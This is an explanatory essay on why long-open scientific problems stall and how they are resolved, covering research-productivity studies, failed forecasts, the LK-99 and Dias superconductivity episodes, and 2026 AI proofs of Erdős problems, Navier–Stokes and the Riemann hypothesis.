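Chance can also produce multiple independent discoveries. Suppose that a large number of possible discoveries each attract an average of one independent finder over some period, at random. By the Poisson formula, 37 per cent ($e^{-1}$) would have no finder, 37 per cent would have exactly one, and 26 per cent would have two or more. Among the discoveries actually made, 42 per cent would therefore have more than one finder, even though no prerequisite had recently arrived.

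If several people independently solved a problem soon after a new tool appeared, following decades of failure, that would be better evidence that the tool was the cause, though not proof. Maynard and Tao independently found the same new weights for the problem of prime gaps in 2013, but the theorem they needed dated from 1965. The attention the problem drew after Zhang's proof may have mattered more than any new tool. Bednorz and Müller seem to have had no close rival, as we would expect if they were searching where others were not.

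### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They divided the technology's rate of improvement by the number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and wages. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but maintaining that pace in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists estimated that research effort across the US economy must double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

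Output per chip researcher fell 18-fold in about 43 years, halving roughly every ten years. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, the growth rate would also have halved every decade, and outsiders might have concluded that chip technology had stalled. A field can therefore stall because effort fails to grow, even if nobody leaves. Mathematical conjectures may be another example, if the yearly chance of a proof stayed flat while the number of mathematicians grew.

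The result depends on treating each doubling as the same amount of progress. A doubling now adds billions of transistors to a chip, where it once added thousands. If we counted transistors instead, output per researcher would have risen enormously.

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, tried to measure knowledge with an index that compares the information in a collection of papers with and without the structure that citations give it. Across 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, the number of papers grew exponentially, while the index rose almost linearly. They also looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long proofs took, but this sample leaves out problems that are still open, as did the early forecast for P versus NP. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their index is new and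 not yet widely accepted.

Russell Funk, one of Kang's co-authors, also worked with Michael Park and Erin Leahey on the best-known claim of a slowdown. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, published in 2023, they studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used a measure called the CD index, which in simplified form is

$$CD=\frac{n_F-n_B}{n_F+n_B+n_R}.$$

Here $n_F$ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, $n_B$ the number that cite both, and $n_R$ the number that cite only its references. A score near 1 means later researchers stopped citing the work that came before the paper. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010.

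Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that faulty records produce much of this decline. If a database has no references for a paper, $n_B$ and $n_R$ are both zero, and the paper scores 1 if it has any citations. Such gaps are more common in older records, so the early averages are too high. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a decline remains after they allow for these papers. Reference lists have also grown longer, which tends to lower the score regardless of how original a paper is.

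Park and his co-authors found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so even a real fall in average disruptiveness would not show that breakthroughs have become rarer. *Science slow down* (2025), a researcher's blog post, adds that people can discover quantum mechanics only once and are bad at judging how often rare events happen. Output per researcher could also be falling because the easier problems were solved first, in which case the fall would not favour any of the five explanations for why a particular problem stalls.

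### AI tools and the range of topics

If researchers crowd into safe topics, new tools could spread them out or make the crowding worse. For *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI and checked its classifications against experts' judgements. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

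Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. To compare the range of topics, Hao's team represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered a range 4.63 per cent smaller than samples of other papers. The range was smaller in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields. Scientists used AI more in areas with plenty of data, while an area's funding and popularity made little difference.

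Hao and colleagues interpret this as AI drawing scientists towards established topics. The comparison does not show that science as a whole has narrowed, because AI papers were a tiny share of the total. Part of the gap may also come from wording, since papers that mention neural networks will look somewhat alike whatever their subject. Most of the evidence predates large language models.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited than other papers, especially when researchers adapt AI to the needs of their field. Papers can be novel in this sense even if AI draws researchers toward the same problems. For example, using a neural network may be new to one part of chemistry, even if hundreds of chemists try it on the same well-documented molecules.

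The link with data may matter more for stalled problems than the 4.63 per cent. AI was able to transform protein structure prediction because experimenters had spent decades building a public archive of structures. Where no such archive exists, the data must be collected first, and researchers who move to data-rich topics will not be doing that work.

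## The record of forecasts and false breakthroughs

Writers who argue that experts can't see a breakthrough coming often quote the same three remarks. All three have a basis in fact, but the usual retellings leave out what the speaker was talking about. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that flight was fifty years away. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called atomic power "moonshine". In early 1939 Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10 per cent chance, less than four years before he produced one.

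### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

Wright's remark survives in three versions, all recollections. In a November 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes, he recalled telling his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. In another account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he predicted that men would fly, but not within the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered the phrase as "not within a thousand years".

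Wilbur Wright made his forecast privately, just after the brothers' disappointing glider trials of 1901. He thought of the time and money they had spent and considered the experiments a failure. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had watched the trials, was more hopeful and assured them that nobody had ever done better.

Rutherford spoke publicly at a meeting of the British Association in September 1933. A New Zealand newspaper reported that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine (Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom*, 1933). But Rutherford had added a condition, "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" (Invention & Technology, *The Atom Bomb Part 1*). He was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, and he was right about that method, which was a hopelessly inefficient way to generate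 power (the physics blog Backreaction, *Advent calendar 23*, 2011).

Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission five years after Rutherford's remarks, so Rutherford could not have been dismissing it, though people sometimes suggest he was. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction that same September, as If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts. In such a reaction, a neutron splits or transforms a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that do the same to other nuclei. Szilard did not know of an element that would behave this way.

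Leo Szilard looked for an element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction for five years and then gave up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he learned that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he saw at once that the fragments would have too many neutrons for their charge and should emit some. By the end of January he had cancelled the withdrawal.

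Fermi had independently thought of the same possibility and had already spoken about it at a private meeting in Washington. When Szilard sent word through the physicist Isidor Rabi that they should keep it secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow, which he put at 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in an afternoon. Fermi also found them in his own experiment.

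Fermi's 10 per cent was probably too low, given the physical reason Szilard had for expecting neutrons. But events given a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so a single success does not prove the forecast wrong. The story also depends on Szilard's memory of an argument he won. He and Fermi were then too optimistic. After some encouraging measurements that spring, they believed uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out an error in their reasoning. Szilard turned to graphite, and in July he calculated that it was much more promising.

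### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, uses Wright and Fermi in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that a breakthrough often seems decades away until shortly before it happens. He was answering people who wanted to wait for a clear sign that AGI was near before preparing for it. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave a building, whereas people who see only smoke may take their cue from others. In one experiment, students alone in a room that filled with smoke reacted 75 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky expects every early sign of AGI to be open to dispute, as the smoke was.

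Yudkowsky gives three reasons why breakthroughs can surprise experts even when they are close. First, "fifty years away" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and a researcher can think that fifty years before a solution or two years before it. Second, the date depends on what the best-informed group knows, and most experts are outside that group. Third, people judge a problem's difficulty by the tools they have. He estimates that one graduate student in machine learning could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

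Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI researchers, who agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs scored between 50 and 60 per cent, and a method that reached 70 appeared within months. The forecast had not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote about it, though programs have since passed 90 per cent.

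The weakness in this argument is that people tend to remember the forecasts that turned out wrong. Yudkowsky concedes that some people correctly said flight was decades away, but nobody quotes them. One reader of the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the right forecast is that it will take another 20 rolls on average.

The same is true of research if the hazard rate is constant. Suppose that a hundred problems each have a 2 per cent chance of being solved in any year, so that the average wait is fifty years. An expert on each one says "fifty years", which is correct. The chance that a given problem is solved within two years is

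$$1-0.98^2\approx 4\%.$$

If about four in a hundred experts soon turn out to be wrong, essays about failed predictions will quote those four, even though the other 96 were no wiser. We would need all hundred forecasts to find out whether experts are biased.

Optimists have also been wrong, as Heckler was about an HIV vaccine in 1984. According to *Timing Technology*, people foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and displays were good enough. Its main example is a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers described much of what became ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s. Few of them profited, because they were years too early or too late. But people can also wait too long for better equipment. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the headset company Oculus, said someone could have built its first headset in 2007 for a few thousand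 dollars if anyone had been paying attention.

The selection effect removes most of the evidence that experts are too pessimistic, but it does not make the pessimists' forecasts useful. If an unsolved problem has the same chance of being solved each year, "fifty years" can be the correct average wait and still give no warning of when the solution will come, which is close to Yudkowsky's point. But he goes too far in saying that timing can rarely be forecast with confidence more than a year or two ahead. The growing range of aeroplanes before 1919 and Bardeen's 1955 list of what was still missing were both better guides than how hard the problem felt, though only people who knew what a solution would have to contain could use such signs.

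### What evaluations of forecasts have found

A fairer test checks every forecast in a large set. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, so the average in the other fields must have been well below half. We would expect this pattern if forecasters did best where they could extend a steady trend, as they could with the price and power of computer chips.

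Two later evaluations also found that computing was easier to forecast. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found that predictions about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data did not explain why. In a 2018 article, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, but found that it differed greatly between technologies that gather or process information and those with mainly physical effects.

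Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. In an earlier report for the US Defense Department, team member Carie Mullins found that extending quantitative trends predicted dates more accurately than asking for opinions, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The teams overlapped, so the two studies should not count as independent confirmation.

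Forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This is the most relevant result for Yudkowsky's argument, because it is evidence against a general habit of thinking that things are further off than they are. But people seldom publish a dated forecast for something they consider hopeless, so a collection of forecasts will contain few like Wright's. Scoring also requires judgement, and Fye and colleagues had to interpret many forecasts, especially those from government documents, before they could check them. New Space Economy repeats a warning about forecasts that lack dates, measures or testable events.

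These results group forecasts by field, method and horizon, but not by whether they concerned breakthroughs or steady improvement, and accuracy probably differs a good deal between the two. A forecaster who extended the trend in superconducting temperatures from 1973 would have had a good record for thirteen years and then completely missed the jumps of 1986 and 1987. Quantitative methods can therefore score well on average and still miss the few events that matter most to someone waiting for a stall to end.

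### LK-99

False breakthroughs test forecasters differently, because forecasters must judge them within days. On 22 July 2023 Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea posted two papers about LK-99, a grey-black lead phosphate mineral with copper in place of some of the lead. They claimed it superconducted at ambient pressure up to at least 400 K, or 127 °C, which would have tripled the ambient-pressure record. They had measured a steep drop in resistance and filmed a flake that partly floated above a magnet. The recipe needed only common chemicals and a furnace, so laboratories and amateurs around the world tried it immediately.

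The first results were contradictory. On 31 July, groups in New Delhi and Beijing reported that their samples did not superconduct. The same day, Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted calculations showing that LK-99 might have a feature often associated with high critical temperatures. On 1 August, a team in Wuhan released a video of a speck that tilted up over a magnet. On prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, the price of contracts on a successful replication rose steeply after Griffin's calculations and the Wuhan video, then collapsed within about a week.

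Chemists and physicists then explained both original observations. A group at Peking University showed that its samples half-floated because they were ferromagnetic, like iron, though only weakly. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature at which the resistance dropped, 104.8 °C. Copper sulfide changes crystal structure at about 104 °C, and its resistance falls sharply as it cools past that temperature. The Korean recipe leaves copper and sulfur behind, and the Korean team had reported copper sulfide as an impurity.

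Jianlin Luo's group in Beijing tested this explanation by making one sample with 5 per cent copper sulfide and another with 70 per cent. When cooled, only the second showed the plunge in resistance. In mid-August, researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99 without the sulfur. The crystals were purple, transparent and highly insulating. Dan Garisto reported these findings in *Nature* on 16 August, less than four weeks after the claim.

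### The Dias retractions

The claims of Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, took much longer to discredit. In October 2020 his group reported in *Nature*, one of the most selective journals in science, that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen superconducted at 288 K (15 °C) under a pressure of 267 GPa. Other physicists asked how the group had processed its magnetic data. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022 because the group had subtracted the background signal by a method that the paper did not describe. Dias and his co-authors objected to the retraction.

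In March 2023 *Nature* published a second claim from Dias, this time of superconductivity in lutetium hydride with some nitrogen at 294 K and only 1 GPa. Many laboratories can reach that pressure, whereas few can work at the 267 GPa of his first claim. Two months later a group in Nanjing reported that it had found no superconductivity in a similar compound. Russell Hemley's group in Chicago reported supporting evidence, but it had measured a sample from the Rochester laboratory, so it had not tested whether anyone else could make the material. *Nature* retracted the paper that November at the request of eight of its eleven authors. In 2024 investigators for the university concluded that Dias had committed research misconduct, including fabricating data. He has denied misconduct.

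### How much to believe a new claim

The table lists five of the best-known claims of superconductivity at or near room temperature. The gold–silver claim was for a somewhat lower temperature, but Dev Kumar Thapa and Anshu Pandey put "ambient temperature" in the title of their first paper.

| Year | Material | Claimed Tc | Pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Graphite powder treated with water | Above 300 K | Ambient | No accepted confirmation |
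| 2018 | Gold–silver nanoparticles | 236 K | Ambient | Brian Skinner found the same noise in two separate curves; no accepted confirmation |
| 2020 | Carbon–sulfur hydride | 288 K | 267 GPa | Retracted in 2022 |
| 2023 | Nitrogen-doped lutetium hydride | 294 K | 1 GPa | Retracted in 2023 |
| 2023 | LK-99 | At least 400 K | Ambient | Impurities explain the data |

None of the five claims in the table has held up. Laplace's rule would give the next claim a 1 in 7 chance, but that is surely too high, since the table leaves out claims that failed without attracting attention.

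Suppose instead that 2 per cent of serious claims are right. Bayes' rule shows how to revise this figure when new evidence $E$ arrives:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose a competent laboratory, using its own samples, would confirm a real superconductor 70 per cent of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 5 per cent of the time. The first figure is not higher because recipes are often incomplete. One confirmation then multiplies the odds by 70/5, or 14, raising them from 1:49 to 14:49, a probability of 22 per cent.

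We can assume that the chance of seeing a video of a partly floating sample is 90 per cent if the claim is right and still 50 per cent if it is wrong, because ordinary magnetism can produce the same effect.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1 | 2% |
| A video of partial floating | 1.8 | 4% |
| One laboratory tries and confirms it | 14 | 22% |
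| Two laboratories try and both confirm it | 196 | 80% |
| One laboratory tries and fails | 0.32 | 0.6% |
| Twenty try, and we hear only that somebody succeeded | 1.6 | 3% |

The last row explains much of the excitement over LK-99. If twenty laboratories test a false claim, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly confirming it, the chance that at least one does so is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. A reported success is then almost no evidence for the claim unless we also hear about the failures. The calculation assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. The same impurity may mislead two groups that follow the same recipe, in which case the second confirmation adds little.

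The starting probability matters too. The 1986 claim of 35 K was much less extraordinary than a claim of 400 K, so a physicist might reasonably have given it a 20 per cent chance of being right. One confirmation would have raised that to 78 per cent and a second to 98 per cent, and the claim had two confirmations by the end of that year.

### What separated the real ones

Prestige and first impressions were poor guides to which claims would hold up. Physicists at first doubted Bednorz and Müller's result, while *Nature* published both of Dias's claims after peer review. Theoretical support was not much more reliable. Griffin's calculations made LK-99 seem more credible, and the reasoning that led to the cuprates was probably mostly mistaken.

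Replication with independently made samples was a much better guide, especially when groups measured both zero resistance and the Meissner effect. LK-99 never passed either test convincingly. Purifying the samples also helped, since the first cuprate's signal became clearer as chemists isolated the right compound, while LK-99's disappeared when they removed the impurities. Real discoveries also allowed other researchers to go further within months, as Chu and Wu did with YBCO.

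These signs appear after an announcement, so they would not have helped anyone forecast the 1986 discovery. But they do suggest caution about the 151 K result of 2026 until another laboratory has quenched its own crystals.

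## Trials of AI systems on old open problems

Mathematics has given AI systems their clearest trial on old problems because a computer can check a suitably written proof within a day, while physicists must wait for another laboratory before they can trust a new superconductor. In 2025 and 2026 these systems settled conjectures that had been open for decades, and the results are evidence about why those problems had stalled. If a system solves an old problem with little effort and known methods, nothing essential was missing, and people had tried either too little or the wrong things. Failure is harder to interpret, because a prerequisite may be missing or the system may not be good enough yet.

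### Forgotten problems and famous ones

Many of the trials use problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has catalogued 1,217 on a website, and 652 were still unsolved in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature, which was useful only as a literature search. In January 2026 OpenAI and another company, Harmonic, announced a solution of their own, but TechSpot reports that some mathematicians found it similar to earlier human work.

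AI systems have since produced solutions that really were new, but the problems vary widely in difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the solved problems were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. The solutions to these problems were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. These are good examples of problems that stayed open because too little effort went into them, but they are weak evidence about problems that experts had worked on for years.

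A few of the solved problems were famous. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had tried and failed to disprove it himself, was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports a cost of less than $2,000 for each, while Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* gives $2,000 for all ten together. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that it did not disclose how many. The success rate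 is therefore unknown, and would be 50 per cent if OpenAI tried 20 problems in total but 2 per cent if it tried 500.

Older models could apparently have solved some of the ten problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, have since proved one of them in an ordinary chat window. Perhaps nobody had asked these models to try it before. However, the users who later did so knew that a proof existed, which is a large hint.

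### A list chosen in advance

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tried to supply the missing count of failures. It asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems that were still open. Each solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He chose 65 problems, which Epoch split into 68 conjectures. Bloom admits that the choice was personal, and seven of the problems concern a single topic he likes, but he made it before anyone knew which ones the models could solve.

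Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It worked without human help or internet access, though it could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program confirmed that the model had proved exactly the statement Epoch had set, without adding any assumptions.

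Lean makes the verdict reliable, but it also makes the test harder, because a model could find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Human mathematicians can cite a known theorem, but a Lean proof must include a proof of any theorem it uses that is missing from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines of Lean.

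A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the official run, but Epoch did not count this result because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved five conjectures in all.

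| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: infinite graphs that nearly split into two groups | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
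| 571: growth rates in graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score of 3 per cent is an average over very different problems. Astra solved problem 74 every time but failed in all 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures. If each of those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 2 per cent. For problems 548 and 571, a single attempt would have missed a solution that Astra was able to find. The cost per solution was roughly $10,000 in the official run and about $44,000 across all attempts.

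Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came in a large release by OpenAI that month. At the rate of 1 per cent a year that Hisano and Sornette's data suggested for conjectures, we would expect fewer than 0.2 solutions among 68 problems in three months. The 17 are better evidence than the ten results of August, because Bloom had fixed the list of problems beforehand. We still cannot work out a success rate for any one system, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the problems the company tried or what it spent.

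Four models with the same budget as Astra solved nothing, which suggests that more attempts alone would not have been enough. But a better model can succeed without new mathematics, so its success can still show that the necessary mathematics already existed.

### A proof that could have come in 1962

Problem 548 is the clearest example. A graph is a set of points, or vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A tree is a connected graph without closed loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with $n$ vertices and more than $\frac{k-2}{2}n$ edges contains every tree with $k$ vertices, as long as $n$ is at least $k$. Since every edge has two ends, this means that a vertex has more than $k-2$ neighbours on average. The result is easy to prove for graphs with twice as many edges. Mathematicians proved the conjecture itself for many special kinds of tree, but not for all trees.

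Astra's proof considers every possible order of the vertices. Choose one vertex of the tree as its root. In a given order, call a neighbour of the first vertex "early" if the vertices up to and including that neighbour do not yet contain a copy of the tree with its root at the first vertex. The key claim is that, averaged over all orders, there are at most $k-2$ early neighbours. If the graph contains no copy of the tree at all, every neighbour is early. With $m$ edges, the average number of neighbours is $2m/n$, so

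$$\frac{2m}{n}\le k-2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\le\frac{k-2}{2}\,n.$$

A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain the tree.

Adamczewski and Bloom mention that the key claim follows by induction, from smaller trees to larger ones. One such proof starts with a tree of two vertices. Any neighbour completes a copy at once, so there are no early neighbours, as the claim requires when $k-2$ is zero. For a larger tree whose root has only one branch, the proof cuts off the root to leave a smaller tree. Suppose the first vertex in the order, $v$, already has a copy of the smaller tree before its neighbour $w$ appears. Joining $w$ to $v$ gives a copy of the whole tree rooted at $w$, and reversing the list from $v$ to $w$ puts $w$ first. Each reversal matches one case with exactly one other, so the larger tree can add at most one early neighbour on average, which is what the claim allows.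 If the root has several branches, one can split the tree there, look for one part first and the other among the later vertices, and use a similar rearrangement.

The new idea is to average over orders of the vertices and let the root swap places with its neighbour. Each step uses only counting and Erdős could have followed it in 1962, so a missing prerequisite cannot explain the 64-year wait. Neglect is also a poor explanation, because specialists regarded the problem as one of the most tantalising in their field. They had probably looked in the wrong places. Chance may also have played a part, since Astra found the proof in only one of three attempts.

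The proof of problem 126 is also short and elementary. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán showed that the sums of all pairs from a set of $n$ whole numbers have at least about $\log n$ different prime factors among them. Erdős asked for any real improvement. Astra proved a bound of about $\sqrt n$, which for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, raises the proven minimum from about 14 primes to about 1,000. It found three apparently different proofs of bounds far above $\log n$. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 by far the hardest of the five and expects mathematicians to need some time to see how it relates to earlier work.

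### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's largest claim took far more effort. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with velocity $\mathbf u$, pressure $p$ and viscosity $\nu$, they are

$$\frac{\partial\mathbf u}{\partial t}+(\mathbf u\cdot\nabla)\mathbf u=-\nabla p+\nu\nabla^2\mathbf u+\mathbf f,\qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf u=0,$$

where $\mathbf f$ is an outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

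On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed under a smooth force. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite and use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force will normally become infinite as well. The hard part is to find a flow in which the enormous terms cancel and leave a smooth force. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up as it shrinks. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed the general approach, according to Scientific American.

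The group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at once. They took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words. OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, then moved them to Navier–Stokes after they solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff also told separate groups which versions of the problem to try and passed useful ideas between them. The evidence is therefore consistent with the proof having come from a recent human method combined with a very large search.

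OpenAI had begun on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumour came from work on the equations without viscosity by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies seeing their work before its release. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI has also said its internal investigation found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Even on its own account, OpenAI knew that other people believed such problems could be solved, which mathematicians of the previous ninety years did not know.

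The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over a review. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed in October that OpenAI's paper does not match the Lean proof published alongside it. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably right, but readers may not be able to rely on the paper to understand the verified proof.

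The solution also leaves open what happens without an outside force. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming infinite speed in that case too. They did not release the numerical data needed to check an important step, so nobody outside the team can yet confirm the result.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) puts the number of problems solved at 377, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts it at 706. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro, according to Monitor.hr's *Napokon računalo koje*. This is strong evidence that many open problems needed little more than an attempt by a capable system, but without a count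 of failures it does not show what share of open problems are like that.

The manuscript that attracted the most attention concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function is zero at infinitely many points whose real part lies between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that this real part is always 1/2, which would keep the count of primes up to $x$ within roughly $\sqrt x$ of the best estimate. OpenAI claimed a weaker "quasi-Riemann" result, that the real part never exceeds 7/8, which would limit the error to roughly $x^{7/8}$.

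Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, one of the number theorists who worked through it, calls it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. The proof relied in part on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, so it might not have been possible a few decades ago. Once those techniques existed, nothing else had to be developed first.

Others soon extended the result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowers the 7/8 bound with help from GPT-6.1 Sol and includes Lean proofs of the improved bounds. In *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), a human author supplied the idea for a different proof, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a first version, and the author improved it. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) treats the 7/8 result only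 as an assumption, because its author had not examined the proof.

OpenAI claimed three more results on 26 October. It released proofs for two, on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and on a widely believed limit to how fast algorithms can be. It withheld the 1,147-page proof of the third, part of the Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee or others have checked the proof, this claim should count for much less than results with public Lean code.

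### Two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, when Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written programs had checked the steps. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, suggesting directions while Claude developed arguments, and that he does not yet understand all of them.

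Claude had failed at the same problem a few months earlier. In that attempt it raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, according to Anthropic. Anyone who concluded from the failure that a mathematical prerequisite was missing would have had to change their mind by the end of the year. The same mistake is possible with the 51 problems still open on Bloom's list.

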